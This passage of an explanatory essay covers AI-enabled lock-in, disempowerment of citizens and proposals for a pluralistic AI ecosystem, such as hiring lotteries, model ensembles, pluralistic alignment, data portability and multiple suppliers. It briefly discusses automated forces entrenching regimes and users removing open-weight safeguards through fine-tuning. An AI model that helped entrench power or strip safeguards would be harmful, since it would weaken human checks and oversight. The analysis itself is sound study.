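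Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wages bring in only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%. Automated police would weaken another check on the government, which is that human officers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

The best evidence for this comes from "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Their governments can depend less on their citizens, and citizens who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics. But these states still need human officials and soldiers, so they are evidence for only part of the argument.

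Network effects could speed up the loss of influence. If most entertainment, news and social life pass through AI systems, a person who refuses to use them is cut off from other people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

The obvious remedies for people's loss of economic and cultural influence can give the state more power over them. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food and housing, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains more control over what they read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible, because people would have lost the economic and political power needed to reverse it.

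People's lack of influence would persist, but society's values could still change. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make culture change faster, with people having less say in where it goes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI, and the expectation of advanced AI could provoke a major social conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against it. The outcome may depend on timing, since strikes work much better while the government still relies on taxes from wages.

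### Rivals, costs and false alarms

Karnofsky, who has argued that lock-in could last for billions of years, calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most causes of change but is less sure it could remove competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still lose a war.

The economist Robin Hanson gives this problem more weight. *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (Hanson, 2021) argues that spying on people and restricting what they can learn is expensive, so a society that does so will tend to lose to one that doesn't. The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on whether control slows growth or only uses up income. If control reduces growth by one percentage point a year, a freer rival that started equally rich will be twice as rich after about 70 years. If control uses up a constant 1% of income and growth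 stays the same, the rival will never be more than about 1% richer.

Karnofsky replied to Hanson that governments could lock in some things without becoming much less competitive. Modern states with very different ideologies and human rights records have competed with one another. A rule about which religion leaders must follow, for example, needn't make factories less productive. Stopping all new philosophy and technology, which Finnveden and colleagues suggest as a last resort, would put a state at a much greater disadvantage while it had rivals.

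Competition could also end. Karnofsky suggests that a few months' lead in AI could become equivalent to a lead of several centuries in science and technology, the great powers might divide up territory by treaty, or defence might become much easier than attack. Today's leading AI companies are only months ahead of their competitors, and nobody has seen a lead that short turn into world dominance. Hanson agrees that a world government or a large advantage for defenders would be a reason to worry.

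Continued competition may not prevent lock-in. Karnofsky points out that it could fill the world with whichever beings work hardest and fight best. No single government would have chosen that outcome, but it could be just as hard to change as one a government had imposed.

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values change, and software that nobody maintains stops working properly. These examples are evidence against AI being stable by default, but they are weaker evidence against the stability of an institution that keeps its original AI and regularly checks later versions against it, because a city cannot consult founders who have died.

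AI surveillance has limits too. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It probably catches all ten, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the police act on every alarm, they make enemies, and if they ignore most alarms, they miss real opponents. People also learn to avoid doing whatever triggers an alarm.

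A second check that was also 99% accurate would cut the false alarms to about 100, but only if its errors were independent of the first system's. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't remove the problem. However, their evidence comes from governments that rely on human police and officials. They also report that Iran's rulers survived the mass protests of January 2026 through extreme violence, with help from foreign militias. This suggests that forces willing to attack the public may matter more to a regime than knowing who its opponents are. If so, automated soldiers would strengthen it more than better surveillance would.

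### What might be worth making permanent

Some lasting arrangements could be good. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two countries that could bind their AI forces to a treaty might avoid wars that neither wants. An open society may also need some permanent rules to stop a future government from abolishing everyone's freedom. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because preventing a more complete lock-in requires locking some things in. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules worldwide could itself become the permanent power the rules are meant to prevent.

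It is also hard to know which rules deserve to last. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argues that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone can see them. If people are 90% likely to be right about each of ten moral principles, and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that they are wrong about at least one.

MacAskill suggests that the liberal values of the US founders might persist for an extremely long time if AI systems came to enforce them. But the original Constitution also required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. The US abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war. An AI that kept the peace and enforced the Constitution as the founders understood it could have prevented the war and kept millions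 of people enslaved.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists all changes except those made through a few processes that people have approved in advance, such as democratic votes. People could then correct mistakes, but only if voters can still change their minds. If voters all take their opinions from one AI system that has learned from them, and trust it so much that their beliefs stop changing, they could go centuries without using their right to amend the constitution.

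## Proposals for keeping many different AI systems in use

Voters who consult several AI systems with different leanings are less likely to end up with a single set of opinions. A pluralistic AI ecosystem, in which many systems with different makers, designs or values stay in real use, could also stop some failures from spreading and give people alternatives to a bad system. But most proposals for creating such an ecosystem reduce only one of the three risks of correlated failure, lock-in and entrenched values, and a few make another worse.

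### Adding chance to screening

Shared screening shuts some people out repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications from 3 million people to employers that used one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would explain. About 26% of Black people's applications and 15% of Asian people's went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US employment standards.

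In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose a remedy that works even if every employer keeps the same algorithm. An employer takes the strongest candidates as usual, then fills the remaining places by lottery among candidates near the cutoff, giving those with higher scores better odds.

Suppose ten hospitals use the same score to choose 20 of the same 100 nurses for interview. If they all take the top 20, the other 80 get no interview anywhere. Now suppose each hospital takes the top 10 and fills the other 10 places by its own lottery among the next 40, with equal odds for simplicity. Each of those 40 then has a one-in-four chance at each hospital and a 94% chance of at least one interview. On average, about 52 nurses get no interview, down from 80.

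In a simulation with three or more employers, the share of people whom every employer rejected fell by more than 20% under the lottery, while the expected quality of those chosen fell by only about 2%. Jain and colleagues also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland to simulate giving job-search help to those most likely to stay out of work for a year. Drawing lots for half the places reduced accuracy by 0.8%. A lottery among people about whom slightly different versions of the model disagreed reduced it even less, because the model's predictions gave little reason to prefer one of them over another.

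The moral argument for lotteries comes from the philosopher John Broome. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first treats the second patient's claim as worthless. But if the chances are 99% and 1%, a lottery that the second patient might win seems unfair, so Jain and colleagues randomize only near the cutoff. They rule out lotteries in criminal trials, where each verdict should depend on the facts of that case.

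Hedden and Raghavan doubt that extra interviews are worth much, because a lottery creates no jobs. They also argue that giving everyone a chance can be less fair than giving some people none. If two candidates' merits would justify chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the stronger one comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against tossing a coin between clearly unequal candidates, but it supports a lottery near the cutoff. If the fair chances are 51% and 49%, tossing a coin comes closer to them than hiring the stronger candidate.

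The shortage of jobs is harder to get around. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary society where one test at the age of sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and warriors get everything worth having. Even a perfectly fair test would leave everyone else with nothing. The paper instead recommends creating more kinds of opportunity and more ways to qualify for each. It judges the severity of a "bottleneck" such as the warrior test by how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects and how strictly it excludes those who fail. A regulator could use the same criteria to decide which shared algorithms to act on, leaving most alone but intervening when one bars people from nearly every nursing job.

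Replacing one vendor with fifty would make such problems harder to find. Because one vendor's algorithms give the same result each time, Bommasani and colleagues could rerun them to calculate what would have happened if every applicant had applied for every position. To do the same with fifty vendors, researchers would need an agreement and software from each. A law could require each vendor to keep a version that auditors can rerun, but this would most burden the small companies that variety depends on.

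### Disagreement as an alarm

An organisation can also guard against correlated failure by asking several models the same question. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, calls this "ensemble governance" and suggests trying it in cities or states first, with the strictest rules for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. Combining commercial models by vote has improved test results only slightly, so a second model may be more useful for showing staff which cases to check.

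Suppose a benefits office asks two models whether each claim is valid, and each model is wrong on 10 claims in every 100. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18 claims. Staff check those and miss only the one claim that both models got wrong. If the models are both wrong on 6 claims, they disagree on only 8, and staff miss 6 errors. In the second case the office has less checking to do and its models look more dependable, but it makes six times as many mistakes. An office has to check a random sample of the claims on which its models agree to find out which case it is in.

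Buying AI systems from different vendors may not make their errors much less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated firms that used LLMs to choose a quarter of applicants for interview. Somewhat more people got no interview at any firm when all the firms used one company's models than when they picked models at random. The same happened when every firm used the latest models, so a rule that requires several vendors will help less if everyone buys each vendor's newest product.

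### Training models to make different mistakes

Different organisations often have to train their models on the same records. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold ask whether models trained this way can avoid all being wrong about the same person. They require each model to be accurate on its own, which rules out making some models worse for the sake of variety. The answer depends on what causes the errors.

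Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a program goes through the data. Suppose 10% of training runs on a set of bank records produce a model that wrongly refuses a particular customer. If five banks each do their own run, the chance that all five refuse her is one in 100,000.

Fresh training runs don't help if the records contain nobody like her. If her group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Cutting that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. The paper proves that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. Five models trained on the same records would then give the banks and the customer what the paper calls "false security".

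For the other kind of error, the paper suggests replicable training. A replicable program that makes the same random choices will usually make the same prediction about a person even if it learns from a different sample of data. Errors therefore depend mostly on the random choices, so banks that share a sample can still avoid sharing many of their errors if each makes its own random choices. Suppose one run is wrong about a person 10% of the time, and changing only the sample changes the prediction 1% of the time. By the paper's theorem, for at least 90% of the samples the banks might share, the chance that five runs are all wrong about that person is at most 0.24%.

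Replicable training at that level can take thousands of times as much data as ordinary training. Collecting a separate dataset for each of the five banks takes only five times as much, so the paper recommends separate data unless someone needs replicability for another reason. It adds that even splitting the existing records can help. If two banks use separate models, each trained on half the data, the models can in theory fail together less often than if both banks shared one model trained on all of it, although each may be less accurate alone.

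These are proofs about yes-or-no decisions, and nobody has yet reported an experiment. The proofs are also less reassuring if all the banks adapt the same pretrained model. Suppose half of the available base models lead to errors about a certain person 20% of the time, and the other half never do. Five banks would all get that person wrong in one case in 100,000 if each chose its base model separately, but in one case in 6,250 if they all used the same one.

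### Assistants that loosen their hold

Personal assistants that hold people to their past values need a different remedy, because variety among the assistants doesn't help. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant's pull on its user should weaken when the user falls behind current conditions. In the notation of their earlier model, where α is the strength of the pull, *V* the user's values and *E* the values that would suit current conditions:

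change in α = κ(α₀ − α) − ηα(*V* − *E*)²

Here α₀ is the normal strength of the pull, κ is how quickly the pull returns to normal, and η is how strongly a gap weakens it. If κ and η are equal, a steady gap of 1 halves the pull, and a steady gap of 2 cuts it to a fifth of its normal strength.

In a simulation of a sudden change in conditions, weakening the assistant's pull on the user was not enough, because the assistant's picture of the user stayed near the old values. Once the pull recovered, the user moved back toward them. Making the picture update faster during the change largely solved the problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make real assistants swing back and forth, and they have not tested the idea on people.

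The formula also requires somebody to know *E*. An assistant can ask its user what they value, but nobody can tell it which values would suit the user best. A developer who chose an answer for a billion people would entrench values much more directly than an out-of-date assistant does. Letting old information expire would be safer, as would showing users their profile every year and asking what has changed. Both would help the assistant update faster without anyone having to decide how people ought to live.

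### One model with many views

A single model can also give people more varied answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism, which could apply when someone asks a model whether to move home to care for an ageing parent.

- **Overton pluralism.** The model gives every reasonable answer, such as moving home, paying for care or sharing the work with siblings. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
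- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that the user chooses, for example as a Confucian or a feminist might.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 60% of Japanese people would move home, so do 60% of the model's answers.

All three are remedies for value entrenchment. They do nothing about outages or lock-in, since one company can still own the model.

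Showing the range of reasonable answers makes replies longer, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Steering a model toward a culture's views can reduce that culture to a stereotype. Matching a model's answers to the views of a population reproduces that population's prejudices in proportion to how common they are, and it isn't clear which population a chatbot with users in every country should match.

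Distributional pluralism can also stop a shared chatbot from helping its users coordinate. If 60% of firms prefer to write the day first in dates and the chatbot recommends that format 60% of the time, two firms that ask it separately will get the same answer only 52% of the time. It would be better for the chatbot to always recommend the same date format, even if the choice were arbitrary.

Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary training makes models less representative. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, on a scale where 0 means an identical spread of answers. For American respondents, Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.36 before the training that makes a model a helpful assistant and 0.52 after it. Most other models they tested changed in the same direction. This is probably because a model first learns to reproduce what many different people write,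 and developers then train it towards the answers raters prefer on average. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Developers have made some progress on all three since then. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present a range of views, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to summarise their responses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adapt a model to a user or group from very little information, and counts this personalisation as steerable pluralism. But an assistant that answers from its user's own viewpoint can keep that user from changing their mind, so personalisation intended to stop AI systems from giving everyone the same values can further entrench each person's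 own.

Steering is also hard to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed organisations' own ways of making decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they did so were about equally accurate. A charity that tested only a model's final decisions could therefore buy one that applies somebody else's priorities, and discover this only when an unusual case comes up.

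### Getting different answers to choose from

Developers usually learn what people value by showing them several answers and asking which they prefer. This method can't reveal a preference for an answer people weren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if every reply is secular.

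To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each, some written to reflect opposite values, such as traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within each country. But when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

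Four answers taken at random from a model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. For answers that emphasised security, it rose from 30% to 53%. Like the lottery that helped models name different cities, this works because the model considers its options together. One model with this instruction produced better training data than 21 models without it. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary answers barely learned to favour a given set of values, but those fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time.

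An AI judge both labelled that training data and graded the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values, but not that people would be happier with them. Zhang and colleagues collected judgments from people in the Community Alignment dataset, which anyone can use. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see where people disagree instead of seeing only an average. In 44% of comparisons, people also explained their choice.

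The dataset covers five languages, English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, all with tens of millions of speakers. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so repeating the work in a hundred more languages would be expensive.

### Local norms instead of universal values

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should stop looking for one set of human values. They say that much work on AI alignment assumes people would agree on ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias. They doubt this because many disagreements persist among well-informed people who have had plenty of time to think.

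They propose that AI systems follow the norms of the setting they are used in. Their four principles are to take account of context, let communities customise their systems, keep adapting as norms change, and spread authority over the rules among many bodies. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise would deal with conflicts between communities, as they already do when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding.

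They also argue that people can coordinate without sharing values. Traffic laws work for drivers who disagree about nearly everything. Similarly, a country could have one invoice format and one protocol for AI agents while AI systems give its people very different advice about their parents. This answers much of the worry that using many AI systems would sacrifice the benefits of common standards, because most of those benefits come from the shared formats and protocols.

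Leibo and colleagues' position is harder to accept on questions of fact. They largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, although they separate disagreements that better information might settle from those it can't. An assistant that adapted to a local belief that a useless medicine works could kill people.

Communities can also be wrong about their own norms, or be trapped in them. An AI assistant in nineteenth-century China that followed local custom would have told parents to bind their daughters' feet, even if those parents hated the custom. Leibo and colleagues accept that coexistence depends on some widely shared limits, such as condemning war crimes, but someone still has to decide who speaks for a community and how its members can dissent. Nobody has tested their framework as a whole.

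### Rules that make it easier to leave

Portability and interoperability laws address lock-in. Since 2018, EU law has let people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave a company. Under regulators' guidance, this right does not cover what the company has inferred from the data. Users can therefore take their conversations with an assistant, but perhaps not what it has concluded about their spending habits.

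Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, and normally to complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let competitors connect to their systems, and in January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how this requirement applies to rival AI services on Google's Android phones. In the United States, the White House told federal agencies in an April 2025 memo to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, including through contract terms on portability.

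These rules make it easier to move data, but a hospital still has to test whether the new model gives safe advice. They also create a privacy risk, because a file containing everything an assistant has stored about a user would be very useful to a thief. And a law that specifies the file format too early may lock everyone into a poor one.

### Open-weight, public and national models

An open-weight model is the best protection against a provider that suddenly changes or withdraws a model. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, and a customer can move between them without rewriting instructions or repeating many tests. But everyone who uses the model is exposed to the same mistakes, so open weights help much less with correlated failure.

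The main drawback of releasing weights openly is that nobody can recall them if a model turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out material that could help someone make biological weapons, and the resulting small models resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, but they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. For the most capable models, a developer could instead license the weights to a few independent hosts, which would give customers a choice of host without giving everyone a copy.

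A publicly owned model can serve people who aren't profitable customers. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, whose weights, training data and code are all open. Its training data covered more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. A company would be unlikely to build a separate model for so few people. Small languages could do badly with many separate systems, because a large multilingual model can apply what it learned from German or Italian to Romansh. For their speakers, one open model that they can adapt may be better than many separate ones.

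National models also protect a country from foreign orders like the one that made two of Anthropic's models unavailable in June, but they may be less independent than they look. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its programme to develop national models, after finding that Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national programme openly built a version of its Southeast Asian model on Qwen. Building on Qwen saves a great deal of money and can improve service in local languages, but any flaws in the Chinese model may carry over.

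Public ownership can also make value entrenchment worse, because a government that runs the nation's main AI adviser can influence what people believe about the government. An independent board could help, as it does for some public broadcasters. Open training data could also help, because outsiders could check what the model had learned from.

### Three suppliers and one cloud

prue recommends that governments buy from a range of AI companies and also use different makes of chip. The precedent is a US Defense Department policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required at least two plants to be able to make each critical chip. The second plant often made a copy of the first one's design. The policy therefore protected the military if a plant burned down but not if the design had a flaw.

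The benefit of adding suppliers of an AI service depends mostly on what they share. Suppose a hospital's AI triage assistant is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The hospital adds two equally reliable suppliers and can switch between all three instantly. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are down at once is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if all three run on the same cloud, and outages that take them all down at once cause half of each supplier's downtime, the hospital has no working assistant at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

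| | Time without any assistant each year |
|---|---|
| **One supplier** | 88 hours |
| **Three suppliers on one cloud** | 44 hours |
| **Two suppliers on one cloud, one on another** | 26 minutes |
| **Three suppliers with independent faults** | 32 seconds |

If three suppliers share a cloud, adding more suppliers, even dozens, would barely reduce downtime. Moving one of the three to another cloud removes 99% of the remaining downtime. A buyer therefore needs to know which cloud each supplier uses, but many contracts don't include this information.

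The calculation leaves out the surge in demand after a failure. If every hospital in a region has the same backup supplier, they will all turn to it at once and may overload it. The calculation also covers only outages, and three suppliers on three clouds can still make the same error, such as misreading the same foreign diploma.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to assess whether a contract for a critical service would make them too reliant on one supplier, and to have a plan for leaving. In November 2025 supervisors named 19 suppliers to oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The act doesn't limit how many banks can depend on one model, and no major government appears to have set such a limit.

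A limit on each model's share of users would be hard to design. If no model could serve more than 30% of hospitals, some hospitals would have to use a worse one, and their patients would get worse care every day in return for protection against a rare disaster. The limit would also achieve little if the models in use had the same weaknesses. It makes most sense where simultaneous failures do far more harm than failures spread over time, as with hospitals that rely on one another in an emergency.

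### Practising without AI

The most dependable backup may be one that doesn't use AI. Suppose the hospital keeps its single supplier, but its staff can do 80% of the usual work on paper during an outage. In 88 hours of downtime, it would lose the equivalent of about 18 hours of work, less than half of what it would lose with three suppliers on one cloud and no fallback. Paper also works when an official order or a power fault stops every model at once, and it lets the hospital keep working while it changes suppliers.

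People can serve as a fallback for an AI system only if they can still do the job without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28% in the months before they started using it to 22% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the study doesn't prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skills, but it is a good reason to test a fallback before relying on it.

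Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU financial firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. A yearly test can reveal an outdated phone list, but it is probably not frequent enough to maintain a doctor's skill at visual diagnosis. A clinic that worked without AI one day a month would lose about 3% of the tool's benefit, and would find out each month how much worse its staff had become at working without it.
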